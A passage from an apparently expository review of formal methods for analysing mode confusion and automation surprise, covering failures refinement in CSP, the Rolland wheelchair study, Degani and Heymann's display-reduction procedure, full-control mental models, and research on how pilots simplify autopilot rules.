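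REQM is the user's mental model of the same behaviour. Bredereke and Lankenau describe it as a "parallel universe" in the user's mind, which changes state with each event just as the machine does. To compare the two, everyone must agree on what the events are. Bredereke and Lankenau think this is safe to assume for safety-critical systems, because pilots and cockpit designers do not argue about whether pressing a button or lighting a sign matters.

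SENSE turns events in the outside world into events that the user perceives. A tone may sound in a noisy room without the caller hearing it, and even a clear tone takes a moment to register. SENSEM is the user's idea of how well their senses work. A caller who knows that the room is too noisy will not be surprised to hear nothing. Bredereke and Lankenau therefore compare SENSE(REQ), the machine as the user perceives it, with SENSEM(REQM), what the user expects to perceive.

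The last part of the definition is abstraction, which removes differences that do not matter for safety. A wheelchair about to turn its wheels to 30 degrees is in a different state from one about to turn them to 35, but the difference may not matter for avoiding an obstacle. Without abstraction, nearly every state would be a separate mode, because some sequence of inputs can distinguish almost any two. Users also simplify, concentrating on what seems relevant to the task, and they may leave out the wrong things. The definition therefore has one abstraction for the requirements, AR, and another for the mental model, AM.

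| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automation surprise | SENSE(REQ) is not a failures refinement of SENSEM(REQM) |
| Mode | A set of failures describing what may happen from now on, after abstraction to what matters for safety |
| Mode confusion | After abstraction on both sides, the machine as perceived is not a failures refinement of what the user expects to perceive |

A state is also a set of failures describing the possible future, but it uses the full description. A mode is therefore a state of the simplified description, and two modes differ only if something relevant to safety could happen differently. In the small example, the machine and the user's model are in different modes from input b onwards, although their outputs still agree for a while.

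The definition covers every possible sequence of events, so a single mismatched sequence is enough to count as mode confusion. A pilot who misunderstands one rare mode therefore counts as confused for a whole career, even if that mode never comes up. This is not how people ordinarily use the word "confused", but it lets an engineer search a design for confusions before anyone operates it.

It also makes mode confusion a broad term. If a mode is just possible future behaviour, any surprise that matters for safety involves two different modes. An autopilot's unexpected descent because of a faulty sensor would count, provided the system description includes the fault. Bredereke and Lankenau accept this, and say that a surprise is a mode confusion unless abstraction removes it.

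They also say that every mode confusion is an automation surprise, which does not quite follow from their definitions. A user may know the system correctly in full detail and then simplify it badly, so that the refinement fails only after abstraction. The 2002 paper describes this case as one of the causes of mode confusion.

That earlier version had a single mental model where the 2005 paper has SENSEM(REQM), so it did not separate beliefs about the machine from beliefs about one's own senses. It had no separate definition of automation surprise, and it listed three causes of confusion instead of four. The new cause is a lapse or mistake in using a correct mental model. Bredereke explains in *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions* that he and Lankenau had previously counted such errors as incorrect knowledge.

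### Two models or one

The idea of using failures refinement came from Bettina Buth, also at the University of Bremen, who in 2001 compared two ways of checking kill-the-capture. The first, Rushby's, used a single set of Murphi rules for both the autopilot and the mental model. For the second, Buth wrote them as separate CSP processes and compared them using FDR, a model checker. FDR looks for a trace or a refusal that one process has and the other does not allow, then prints the events that lead to it.

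Buth preferred FDR, partly because it keeps the two models separate. Combéfis (2013), in *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, adds that an analyst using Rushby's method must already have some idea of where the models might diverge before writing the equation that links them. Buth's method does not fully remove this difficulty, because the analyst must still know which part of the system to model. Combéfis also notes that FDR's error traces are hard to translate into what a person would experience. Some traces reflect a mistake in the model, or events the analyst added only to make the check work.

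According to Bredereke and Lankenau, Rushby eventually agreed that using two models would have been better. His published comment is milder. He wrote that tools such as FDR can compare two descriptions directly, while Murphi has to do it "somewhat indirectly". He thought his approach worked in simple cases, but that more complicated ones might need an explicit relation between the two models.

### Is one direction enough?

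Buth checked refinement in both directions, so the machine and the mental model had to be equivalent. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, everyone else who used a model checker for this purpose also required equivalence, as does Leveson's definition. Bredereke and Lankenau require only that the machine refine the mental model, so the user may allow for things that the machine never does.

The two requirements are equivalent for a user with definite expectations, such as the demanding caller, whose mental model never leaves open whether an event is possible. If the machine lacked one of that model's traces, it would at some point refuse an event that the model requires it to accept, and the refinement would fail. A machine that refines such a model therefore matches it exactly, as only the first phone in the table does. So the disagreement is only about users who are unsure whether an event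 is possible.

Requiring equivalence would count the uncertain caller as confused about every phone in the table, even the one that always gives the right tone, because the caller allows for refusals that never occur. Bredereke and Lankenau consider this too strict. For example, users seldom know exactly when a machine will respond, but a caller who expects a tone within five seconds is not confused just because it always comes after two. Bredereke and Lankenau find some support in Sarter and Woods, who describe a mode error as something the user does wrong rather than just a gap in the user's knowledge.

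Bredereke and Lankenau suspect that other researchers insisted on equivalence because of their tools, since FDR was the only model checker that could test for failures refinement. This doesn't explain why Buth, who had FDR, still checked refinement in both directions. They attribute her choice to the notion of mode confusion she took over from Rushby. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann insisted on equivalence because they wanted to find the smallest mental model that is safe to use. Bredereke and Lankenau agree that this model should be equivalent to the machine, but they treat correctness and minimality as separate questions.

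On the other side, Degani and his colleagues argued that being unable to anticipate what a machine will do leads users directly into confusion and error. Combéfis and Pecheur's *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction* (2009) gives an example of a user who allows for more behaviour than the machine has. In everyday terms, the machine has a start button, and once it is running, the user can press stop or it may finish by itself. The user wrongly believes that stop already works before start, and that pressing start may leave the machine in a condition where nothing works.

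This user's model contains every trace of the machine, so comparing traces reveals no error. Failures refinement detects the first mistake, because the machine refuses "stop" at the beginning and the user's model does not allow that refusal. It misses the second. A user who thinks the stop button may be dead will not be surprised when it works, but may not try it when it is needed.

Combéfis and Pecheur propose a test that treats commands and observations differently. At every point, the commands in the mental model must be exactly those the machine accepts, but the user may expect observations that never come. This test is stricter than failures refinement in the stop button example and more lenient in the telephone example, where even the silent phone passes because tones are observations. They justify allowing such missing observations by treating an event that never occurs as one delayed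 indefinitely.

Being strict about commands can also require users to know things they don't need to know. Combéfis and Pecheur modelled an air conditioner from its user manual and found that the user had to keep track of the temperature setting, because the model made the "up" and "down" buttons unavailable at certain settings. If the analyst instead describes the buttons as available but without effect at those settings, the user no longer has to know the setting, even though the air conditioner is the same.

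### A user who expects anything

One-way refinement cannot detect confusion in a user whose mental model contains every possible trace and every possible refusal, so that anything may happen at any time and nothing has to. CSP has a process like this, called CHAOS. The traces and failures of any machine are among those of CHAOS, so every machine refines it and this user never counts as confused. With this mental model, the autopilot in kill-the-capture would pass the refinement check, as would an autopilot that chose its modes at random.

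The same thing can happen on a smaller scale when FDR reports a mismatch, because the analyst can always remove it by making the mental model vaguer at that point. This doesn't improve the machine, and it leaves the user able to predict less of what the machine will do.

Bredereke and Lankenau recognise that uncertainty is a burden, but they exclude it from their definition of mode confusion. In their 2002 paper, they treat a mode change with no visible event as an internal choice by the machine. A user who expects such a choice can, in principle, keep all its possible outcomes in mind. But if nothing reveals which outcome occurred for a long time, there may be too many to track. In their 2005 paper, they class the resulting errors as incorrect use of a correct model. This separates ignorance from false belief, but it also means that a check that finds no mode confusion does not show that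 anyone can operate the machine.

Equivalence would exclude the user who expects anything, but it does not require the machine to be predictable either. In the Boeing 737 autopilot that Rushby analysed, the effect of dialling in a new altitude during a capture depends on where the capture began, which the display does not show. A pilot who knows this but not where the present capture began has a model equivalent to the autopilot as it appears from the cockpit. An analyst checking either relation would find no problem, even though the pilot cannot tell whether the aircraft will level off. Combéfis and Pecheur separately require that the user can always tell which mode the machine is in. Checking this requirement would reveal the problem if the analyst counted levelling off and climbing without limit as different modes.

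### Four causes and five recommendations

Bredereke and Lankenau derive the causes of mode confusion by asking which of the elements in its definition has gone wrong. They draw at least one recommendation for designers from each cause.

| Cause | Part of the definition | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect knowledge | REQM does not match REQ | Document the requirements explicitly and rigorously, so that manuals and training can be complete |
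| Incorrect abstraction | AM does not match AR | Document the safety-relevant requirements separately, or mark them clearly |
| Incorrect observation | SENSEM does not match SENSE | Check that the user can physically observe every safety-relevant event |
| | | Check that these events also reliably reach the user's awareness |
| Incorrect processing | The user makes an error in applying a correct model | Make the machine deterministic, so that the user has only one outcome to follow |

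Incorrect processing does not fit the scheme as well as the others, because no symbol in the definition stands for it. In the definition, the mental model stays the same, but a user who returns to a task may misremember which mode the machine was in. Rushby's "whoops" rule represents such a lapse.

A deterministic machine may still change mode by itself, but it must do so predictably. If the software makes a choice that the user could not predict, the designer should add a visible or audible signal to announce it. Bredereke and Lankenau see this as a more general form of the usual advice to eliminate hidden mode changes. They leave it to psychologists to determine whether users will notice the signal. Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson had objected that users tend to notice only what confirms the mode they expect, and Bredereke and Lankenau count this tendency as a flaw in SENSE.

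Sorting confusions by cause can help in choosing a remedy. The captain in kill-the-capture may not have known that turning the wheel cancels a capture, which would be incorrect knowledge that training could correct. Or the captain may have known this but been unable to notice in time that the capture had begun, which would be incorrect observation. In that case, neither training nor the recommended signal would help, and the designers would have to change what the wheel does.

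Bredereke tried the categories on telephone features such as call waiting, through which the exchange shares control of a call with the caller. Engineers in the industry had compiled 22 examples of such features interfering with one another, and Bredereke found 12 mode confusions in 8 of them. Seven of the confusions came from incorrect knowledge, four from incorrect abstraction and one from incorrect observation.

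One of them resembles kill-the-capture. A telephone user briefly presses the hook to add a third person to a call, just as someone else rings. The exchange has already switched to call waiting, but the user has not yet heard the warning tone, so they expect a dial tone and get the new caller instead. Another took days to discover. Some hotel billing systems could not detect whether anyone had answered, so they charged for any call that lasted longer than a fixed time. Guests who had let a phone ring for too long found out when they paid the bill.

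Bredereke sorted the cases by hand, using an informal notion of mode confusion, so the counts show that the categories are usable but not that the formal definition finds confusions. None of the 12 involved incorrect processing. Bredereke thought the people who compiled the cases might not have been interested in human error, and added an example from Lankenau's mobile phone. Lankenau answered a call while the keys were locked and could not understand why the volume buttons did nothing. He had forgotten the lock and had not looked at the display, which he could not see with the phone at his ear.

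### The Rolland wheelchair

Lankenau was also the user in the main case study, which concerned Rolland, the Bremen Autonomous Wheelchair. Rolland is a commercial electric wheelchair with an added computer, a ring of sonar sensors and a laser range finder. The user steers with a joystick. The software intercepts the joystick's commands to the motor and brakes if the chair is about to hit something.

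It can also steer around obstacles, inferring what the user wants from the joystick's direction. If the right-hand post of a doorway is in the chair's path, the chair goes through the doorway when the joystick points to the left of the post and turns away from the doorway when it points to the right. If the user steers straight at an obstacle, the chair approaches it.

The switch to obstacle avoidance is an indirect mode change. A user who does not notice the detour will probably leave the joystick where it was, and the chair would then continue in the wrong direction. The designers had already addressed this by making the software steer back to the original heading after the obstacle, unless the user moves the joystick.

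The check required a description of the chair and a user's mental model of it. No requirements document existed, so Bredereke and Lankenau reconstructed one from the source code. For the mental model, the only user they interviewed was Lankenau himself, who had driven the chair extensively, had seen its source code and could state his beliefs directly in CSP. They maintain that he did not use his knowledge of the code while driving, and they wrote down his mental model before going back to the code. They concede that an expert cannot reveal the confusions of beginners, and present the study as a demonstration that the method is feasible.

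Lankenau's model had four parts: standing still, driving under the user's control, avoiding an obstacle and steering back. The software was organised differently, as an endless loop that read the sensors, chose a routine and set the motors. Refinement can still compare the two because it depends only on the events each allows or refuses.

The full descriptions were far too large for FDR to check. The abstracted versions replaced the range of speeds, from 42 centimetres a second backwards to 84 forwards, with three values (standing still, slow and fast), and kept only the closest obstacle in the chair's path. Together they took about 720 lines of CSP, excluding comments. A single check covered about 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions.

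Bredereke and Lankenau found the first problem before running FDR, when they had to write down what the user can perceive. In a forward curve, the back of the chair swings out and may come close to something behind the user's head. The chair detects it and changes course or stops, for no reason the user can see. They proposed a light that stays on while the chair is avoiding an obstacle or steering back. FDR later found the same problem. In its example, the user is driving in a fast right-hand curve and sees an obstacle at a safe distance, but the chair stops because of a closer one that the user cannot see.

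FDR also found two problems that were new to them. One arises because the user's senses work at different speeds. The user feels the joystick move at once but may take longer to feel the chair accelerate. In FDR's example, the user pushes the joystick fully forward, then moves it to the right before feeling any response to the first command. They point out that this hardly matters at 6 kilometres an hour, but it could arise wherever people rely on several senses or on several cockpit displays. They solved the problem by keeping the chair's timing slow enough to assume that the senses cause no noticeable delay.

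The other new problem was that Lankenau wrongly believed the wheels always straightened when the chair stopped, so the user could not turn them while the chair was stationary. In fact, moving the joystick to the right at zero speed turns the wheels to the right. This matters in tight spaces, because a chair that starts turning its wheels only once it is moving makes a wider curve and may not get past an obstacle. The fix was to correct Lankenau's belief. Bredereke and Lankenau think an up-to-date requirements document could have prevented the problem.

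FDR's findings surprised someone who knew even the chair's more obscure behaviour, which is the study's best evidence for the method. After these fixes, FDR found no further mode confusions, and because it had searched every possible trace of the abstracted descriptions, this proved that none remained. The proof holds only for Lankenau's mental model, and only while that model stays the same.

None of the fixes behind the proof, as Bredereke and Lankenau describe them, changed the chair's control logic. To deal with hidden obstacles, they replaced a modelled user who believes their vision is perfect with one who knows that some obstacles are out of sight, and left the proposed light out of the model. This change makes the user's expectations vaguer and passes the check. But they warn in the same paper that knowing the limits of your senses does little to prevent mode confusion, because whatever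 you cannot perceive becomes one more possibility to keep in mind.

Bredereke's slides, also titled *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* like the 2002 paper, list another problem that FDR found. The chair steers back after a detour unless the user has moved the joystick, but the abstracted mental model did not handle the joystick's earlier position correctly. The 2005 paper does not mention this problem, which would have been the study's only example of incorrect abstraction. The error may have been in writing the model down and not in Lankenau's understanding of the chair. The two are hard to tell apart because Lankenau was both the user and a co-author of the model.

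## Working out what the display must show: Degani and Heymann

Bredereke and Lankenau proposed a warning light for the wheelchair after noticing that its user could not see some obstacles. Asaf Degani, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, wanted a way to calculate what a display must show. Given a machine and the tasks people use it for, they asked whether the display gives the operator enough information to predict the next mode that matters. This condition is stricter than the theorem about annunciations, which required only that different modes look different.

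*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an incident that led to an early version of the question. On a rainy night, Degani set his cruise control to 40 miles an hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about 10 miles, and by then he had forgotten about the cruise control. At his exit he lifted his foot to slow down for a turn. When the car dropped just below 40, the cruise control took over, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection.

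The car had no indicator to show that cruise control was engaged. Its switches looked the same as if the driver had turned the system on and never set a speed. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told from the switches whether the car would keep slowing. Andre and Degani required the display to be enough without help from the driver's memory.

### Running the gearbox and the manual together

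Heymann and Degani work with four elements in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*. The machine model is a state machine. The task specification divides the machine's states into the modes the operator has to keep track of. The interface consists of the events the operator can trigger or see, and the user model describes the machine's behaviour as the display and the manual present it.

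Their example is a semi-automatic gearbox with three speeds (low, medium and high), which the driver selects by pushing a lever up or pulling it down. The gearbox also shifts by itself between internal settings within each speed. Low has three settings, medium two and high three, which makes eight states. The driver needs to know only which speed is active and which one comes next.

In low, pushing the lever up from the first or second setting selects medium, but pushing it up from the third selects high. If the display shows only the three speeds, a driver in low therefore cannot tell whether the next push will select medium or high.

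Suppose the designers split the low display in two. LOW-1 means a push will select medium, LOW-2 means it will select high, and according to the manual an automatic upshift leads from one to the other. To check this, an analyst runs the machine and the user model together on the same events, much as Rushby did, and examines every pair of states they can reach.

| Event | Gearbox | User model |
|---|---|---|
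| Start | Low, first setting | LOW-1 |
| Automatic upshift | Low, second setting | LOW-2 |
| The driver pushes the lever up | Medium | HIGH |

The last pair is an error state, in which the user model gives the wrong mode. This happens because the user model moves to LOW-2 one shift too early.

In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that the operator would see but that the user model does not include. If, according to the manual, the lever stopped working after two automatic upshifts, the third low setting would be a blocking state, because pushing the lever there does select high. In an augmenting state, the user model includes a change that the machine cannot make, such as a shift to a fourth speed above high. If there are to be no blocking or augmenting states, each model must allow every change that the other allows, which is the equivalence that Bredereke and Lankenau considered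 too strict.

### Changing the altitude during a capture

Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, applied the check to an airliner autopilot with the same capture logic that Rushby later modelled. They worked out the autopilot's behaviour in long flight simulator sessions, with a manufacturer's help, and took the user model from the training manual. The task required the pilot to be able to tell at all times whether the aircraft would eventually level off at the dialled altitude.

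In the combined model, moving the altitude dial during a capture can lead to two states, one in which the aircraft will level off and one in which it will climb or descend without limit. Rushby's model reproduced this ambiguity, which arises because the display does not show the altitude at which the capture began. The check also revealed a similar ambiguity in altitude hold when vertical speed is armed, where moving the vertical speed wheel has two possible outcomes.

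Degani and colleagues also found several reports in the Aviation Safety Reporting System from crews who had changed the altitude setting during a capture. One crew was climbing to 27,000 feet and had passed 26,500 when the controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in 24,000. This cancelled the capture, and the aircraft continued to climb at about 300 feet a minute, too slowly for either pilot to notice. They found out at 28,500 feet, when the controller asked for their altitude.

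The report confirms that the design is dangerous, but it is weak evidence for the ambiguity, because a crew who remembered the manual could have predicted the endless climb after dialling in 24,000. The missing information matters in cases like Rushby's example of 25,500 feet, where the manual's prediction is wrong.

### Merging states to get the display

Checking one proposed display after another could take a long time and might never find a correct one. If the machine is deterministic, a complete description of it is a correct user model, but even for this small gearbox the driver would have to follow 8 states and 18 transitions. Heymann and Degani's procedure starts from the complete description and merges states that the operator does not need to tell apart.

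Two states are compatible, and so may be merged, if they belong to the same mode and every sequence of events possible from both takes them to the same mode. The eight gearbox states form 28 pairs. The procedure immediately rules out the 21 that combine different speeds, then works through the other seven.

| Pair | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low 1 and low 3 | Pushing up selects medium from one and high from the other | Keep apart |
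| Low 2 and low 3 | The same | Keep apart |
| Low 1 and low 2 | Pushing up selects medium from both, but an automatic upshift leads to low 2 from one and low 3 from the other | Keep apart, because low 2 and low 3 are already apart |
| Medium 1 and medium 2 | No sequence separates them | Merge |
| Any two of the three high states | No sequence separates them | Merge |

The third row shows why the procedure has to make several passes. Low 1 and low 2 look compatible until the procedure has separated low 2 from low 3. When a pass separates no further pairs, the remaining pairs can be merged. The reduced model here has five states: the three low settings, medium and high. Heymann and Degani composed it with the gearbox and found no error or blocking states.

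They then reduce the number of events that the display must show. The display can leave out an event that never changes the merged state, and it can use one signal for several events that always have the same effect. Neither rule helps in the gearbox example, because the automatic shifts matter in low even though the driver can ignore them in medium and high. In a more abstract example, the procedure reduced 9 states and 25 transitions to 5 states and 16 transitions, dropped one event and gave two others a common signal.

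The result specifies what information designers should provide, but not how to display it. It can also be awkward to explain, because a merged state may have no natural name, and in the abstract example some machine states belong to two merged states at once. If there are several user models that cannot be reduced further, designers choose between them on other grounds.

The size of the smallest model also depends on which events the analyst starts with. The five-state model requires the driver to count automatic shifts in low. If the gearbox had a lamp that lit only in the third low setting, the driver could ignore the difference between the first two, since a push from low selects medium whenever the lamp is off. In Heymann and Degani's terms, the lamp would split the automatic upshift into two events, one that turns the lamp on and one that does not. Low 1 and low 2 would then be compatible,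 and four states would be enough.

The definition of compatible states also has a gap, because it compares only sequences that are possible from both states. It therefore allows merging a state in which a button works with one in which it does not. A user of the merged model might then press a button that does nothing. This is an augmenting state, and Heymann and Degani's test of the reduced model checks only for error and blocking states.

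### Full-control mental models

Combéfis and Pecheur closed this gap with the test described earlier, which is strict about commands and lenient about observations. A mental model that passes it allows what they call full control. Writing Ac for the commands available at a given moment and Ao for the observations that may occur, the condition is:

Ac(mental model) = Ac(machine) and Ao(machine) ⊆ Ao(mental model)

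This condition must hold after every sequence of events that the machine and the user's model can go through together. Combéfis and Pecheur's procedure for generating such a model therefore merges two states only if they accept the same commands and any event they share leads to states that can also be merged. For the gearbox, it produces the same five-state model. For their air conditioner, it reduces 154 states to 27, because the user can ignore the fan speed, the air swing and whether the machine is cooling at that moment.

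The procedure can also handle a command with several possible outcomes, provided that the resulting states can be merged. For example, pressing a button might put the machine in one of two states, each followed by a different signal, but the user doesn't have to do anything different before the signal arrives. If the two states accept different commands, the procedure finds no adequate mental model. Better training cannot solve that problem, so the designers have to change the machine or give the user more information.

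Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014), in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, tried this on a partial model of the Boeing 777 autopilot, which colleagues at NASA had built in a prototyping tool. Interface designers there described a system by the values of its variables, some of them visible on the display, but the earlier method could represent only events. Combéfis and colleagues extended that method so that a mental model could include rules that depend on a displayed value, such as the lamp in the gearbox example.

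The autopilot model had 38 tables and was too large to analyse whole, so they worked on parts of it. One part had 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions, and its smallest full-control model had 25 states and 180 transitions. For the airspeed tables, the procedure failed to produce a model and printed a sequence of events that showed why. The group followed that sequence and found a potential mode confusion in the design. Analysing the parts separately may miss confusions that arise between them. Although 25 states is far fewer than 7,680, a pilot would still have to learn 180 transitions for one part of one autopilot.

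Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2011), in *Learning system abstractions for human operators*, generated these models another way, using a learning algorithm that proposes a mental model and improves it by checking whether particular sequences must, may or cannot belong to it. They compared this approach with merging on a number of examples, and neither was clearly better. The same group's *A Formal Framework for Design and Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction* (2011) also covers generating manuals and recovery procedures. Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis, in *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control*, point out that a full-control model describes what a perfect operator knows but not how an operator learns it, and they study how to divide the teaching into steps.

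### What the calculation takes for granted

Degani and colleagues assume that the machine is deterministic and that the analyst has a correct model of it. If a worn gearbox sometimes selected medium and sometimes high from the same state, the driver could not predict the gear from any display of that state. Full control relaxes the assumption of determinism only where the different outcomes do not affect what the user can do.

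The method also requires knowing the tasks in advance, because they determine which states can be merged. A driver going down a steep hill might care which of the two medium settings is active, since one may hold the car back more than the other. The five-state model does not show that difference. Anyone who adds a task later has to repeat the merging, and the old display may no longer be adequate.

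The check also assumes that the operator perceives every event the interface announces. In the gearbox, the driver follows the automatic shifts by listening to the engine. A driver who misses the second upshift in low will push the lever expecting medium and get high. The check cannot detect this error, because it always passes the event to both models, and Combéfis and colleagues say that they do not model a distracted operator. A lamp would be safer than a sound here, because the driver can look at it again.

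The later check also does not account for forgetting. The cruise control that surprised Degani would pass it, because the driver presses all the buttons himself and a user model that matches the machine always reflects what he has pressed. The fault appears only under the 1997 requirement that the display be enough without memory. An analyst who wants to protect forgetful operators has to add that requirement separately.

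People may also learn a simpler model than the one in the manual. Gow, Thimbleby and Cairns, in *Automatic critiques of interface modes*, assume that users pick up rules from experience and miss the exceptions. Their method searches a design for rules that hold in nearly all states of a mode, such as a cancel button that returns to the main menu from all but a few screens. The designer decides how close to all states a rule must come, and can then consider removing the exceptions. The researchers had not yet evaluated the method when they published it.

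Heymann and Degani left machines with timing or continuous motion for later research. *Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems* (2020) addresses continuous motion. It treats display design as choosing which sensor readings to show so that the user can work out the quantities that matter for the task and how they will change. Like the earlier work, it covers what information the display contains and assumes that designers will present it well.

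Recent design guidance recommends showing much the same information but does not calculate it. According to *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), a display should show the current mode, its goals and the conditions that will cause the system to leave it. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, requires displays to help operators anticipate future states and relies on user testing to check whether they do.

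*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), the closest recent successor on the formal side, criticises most formal work for using a fixed model of the human or a model of how the human ought to behave. Its method instead learns a finite-state model of the operator from observed behaviour, then calculates whether the automation can guarantee safety with such an operator. If it cannot, the analyst refines the operator model or changes what the automation can do. The behaviour comes from ACT-R, a computer simulation of human cognition, so the method still depends on how well that simulation matches real operators.

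## What operators believe and what they notice

The methods of Rushby and of Bredereke and Lankenau compare the machine with a mental model that an analyst has written down. Degani and Heymann's check also assumes that the operator perceives every event the interface signals. If operators believe something else or miss some of those events, a search can report confusions that no operator would experience and overlook common ones. Psychologists have evidence, mostly from airline pilots, about what operators believe and what they notice.

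### Where the mental model comes from

Analysts have derived users' mental models from training material, from interviews and from watching users work. Training material is the easiest to obtain, and a confusion found this way may affect everyone who learned from the same manual. But the manual may describe the machine badly.

Denis Javaux, a psychologist at the University of Liège, discovered this while trying to write down the rules by which a Boeing 737 autopilot changes mode. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (1998), he reports that the operations manual was sometimes incomplete, inconsistent or wrong. For example, its sections on vertical speed omitted the conditions under which the autopilot drops that mode by itself. To finish the rules for just four modes, he also needed the maintenance training manual, interviews with instructors and a maintenance engineer, and several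 simulator sessions. The MD-11, whose pilot's guide Leveson's group used for their user model, had a similar problem. In a 2005 article for Aviation Today, the human-factors consultant Victor Riley cites a NASA study that counted 289 rules for changes between the aircraft's vertical modes. The pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them.

Interviews reveal what users can put into words, but Bredereke and Lankenau point out that people may believe one thing and act on another. An analyst who observes users instead has to guess the beliefs behind their actions. For example, a pilot who presses the right button may understand the mode or may only have learned the habit.

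A user's mental model changes over time, whatever its source. Users learn and forget, and while working they use only the knowledge that seems relevant. In their review of the field, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu add Donald Norman's observations that mental models have no firm boundaries and that people find them hard to "run" in their heads. State machines differ from mental models in both respects, since they have exact boundaries and run without error.

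Bredereke and Lankenau reply that even an imperfect model is useful, since any confusion it exposes might happen to someone else. That is a good reason to take a reported problem seriously, but not to conclude that there are no problems when a search finds none.

### How pilots simplify the rules

Javaux tried to predict how a pilot's mental model will differ from the full set of rules. He wrote 44 rules for four of the 737's vertical modes, each rule with the conditions that must hold before the mode changes. He proposed that memory simplifies these rules in two ways.

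He called one of these frequential simplification. If a condition is almost always true when a pilot uses a rule, the pilot stops remembering it as a condition. If the whole rule rarely applies, the pilot may forget it altogether.

The other is inferential simplification. People notice a pattern that several rules share, remember it instead of the separate rules, and then apply it to a case it does not fit.

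| What the autopilot does | When it does so | What some pilots remember |
|---|---|---|
| Engages altitude hold | The pilot presses the switch, and the autopilot is not following the glideslope (the radio beam that leads down to the runway) | Pressing the switch is enough |
| Ends a go-around climb by capturing the target altitude, with both autopilots engaged | The aircraft nears the target, which was over 1,000 feet above it when the go-around began, and the tail trim suits a single autopilot | Nearing the target is enough |
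| Leaves vertical speed mode for level change mode | The speed falls more than 5 knots below the selected speed and is not increasing | Nothing |

Pilots use the altitude hold switch several times on a normal flight, but hardly ever on the glideslope. If a controller asks a pilot to level off during the final approach, the pilot may press the switch repeatedly with no effect. The correct procedure is to disconnect the autopilot, turn off both flight directors, re-engage the autopilot and only then press the switch.

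Both kinds of simplification affect the go-around rule. Its extra conditions are nearly always true, so pilots forget them. Pilots also expect a go-around to end like the climbs they know best, in level change and vertical speed modes, which capture the target altitude automatically without those conditions. If one of the conditions is false during a go-around, the aircraft climbs through its target altitude.

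Javaux had first tried a simpler measure, the average number of conditions a pilot must check to decide whether a rule applies. Suppose a rule has three conditions joined by "and", each as likely to be true as false. The pilot always checks the first condition, checks the second only if the first is true, and checks the third only if both are true, so the average is 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75. The highest scores went to rules that give pilots trouble during an approach, but Javaux concluded that the measure could not predict what pilots would get wrong, partly because it treats each rule in isolation.

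His account also leads to the advice that if a condition is usually true, the display should make it obvious when the condition is false, and should never signal this by removing something. The autopilot display in the kill-the-capture example violated this rule when its ALT window went blank.

The evidence for the theory was still thin in 1998. Javaux estimated the frequencies by asking instructors, some of whom rarely flew with passengers. He developed the theory partly to explain difficulties that Sarter and Woods had already found, so it is unsurprising that it explains them. Instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena confirmed several of its new predictions, but he had not yet tested any in an experiment with pilots. In *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems*, Javaux (2002) connects users' knowledge with implicit learning, which is learning from experience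 without trying to.

### Checking the simplified model

Javaux's theory gives an analyst a reason to leave a rule out of the mental model. Crow, Javaux and Rushby left the rare switch to open climb out of the mental model of the A320's speed protection, and the model checker reported the resulting mismatch. The altitude hold rule is simple enough to work through by hand.

| Event | Autopilot | Simplified mental model |
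|---|---|---|
| The autopilot captures the glideslope | Glideslope | Glideslope |
| The pilot presses the altitude hold switch | Glideslope | Altitude hold |

With the complete rule in the mental model, the two columns would still agree after the second event.

Crow and colleagues also wanted to know how much pilots can safely forget. In a study Javaux was conducting for Airbus, seven instructors and test pilots considered the 268 possible mode changes on the A340. They rated how important it was for safety that pilots know each condition for these changes, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very). Conditions with an average rating of at least 2.5, the middle of the scale, went into what the researchers called a minimal safe mental model.

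| Kept | Dropped, with average rating |
|---|---|
| The pilot has pressed both autopilot buttons | The nose is between 10 degrees down and 22 degrees up (1.5) |
| The speed is within its limits | The aircraft is banked less than 40 degrees (1.5) |
| Approach mode is armed or engaged | Go-around mode (1.8) or roll-out mode (1.3) will do in place of approach mode |

Crow and colleagues proposed putting these ratings into the model checker, then raising or lowering the threshold to find the smallest mental model that still fits the aircraft, but they had not yet done so. The model in the table would fail a strict comparison because it predicts that both autopilots will engage in a 45-degree bank, which the aircraft prevents. So an analyst would first have to decide which mismatches are dangerous.

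Experts would again have to make that decision, and the study gives reason to be careful with their opinions. The seven agreed about some mode changes and differed widely about others. They said they had tried to recall incidents in which not knowing a condition would have been dangerous. Crow and colleagues warn that this method is likely to miss rare cases, as it did with the switch to open climb.

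### Simulator trials on known traps

Sarter and Woods tested airline pilots' knowledge more directly. They used full-mission simulators of the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320 to put the pilots in situations where the automation's behaviour is hard to predict. Riley describes three of these situations.

In one scenario, the pilot of a 737 has to abandon a takeoff at low speed. Pilots usually practise this at high speed, where pulling the thrust levers back to idle also disengages the autothrottle. Below 64 knots the autothrottle stays engaged, and Javaux explains that if the pilot lets go, the levers move forward again towards takeoff thrust. In another scenario, the pilot has to leave the 737's approach mode after it has captured the landing beam, which poses the same difficulty as the altitude hold example.

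The third was a go-around in the A320 from below 100 feet. The aircraft's thrust lever selects a mode while the autothrottle is engaged and commands thrust directly when it isn't. During a go-around, the autothrottle stays engaged above 100 feet but disengages below that height, so the same lever position gives full thrust. Only one of 18 pilots completed the manoeuvre without exceeding the flap speed limit, and he did it by switching off all the automation and flying by hand. Five let the aircraft reach its maximum operating speed near the ground.

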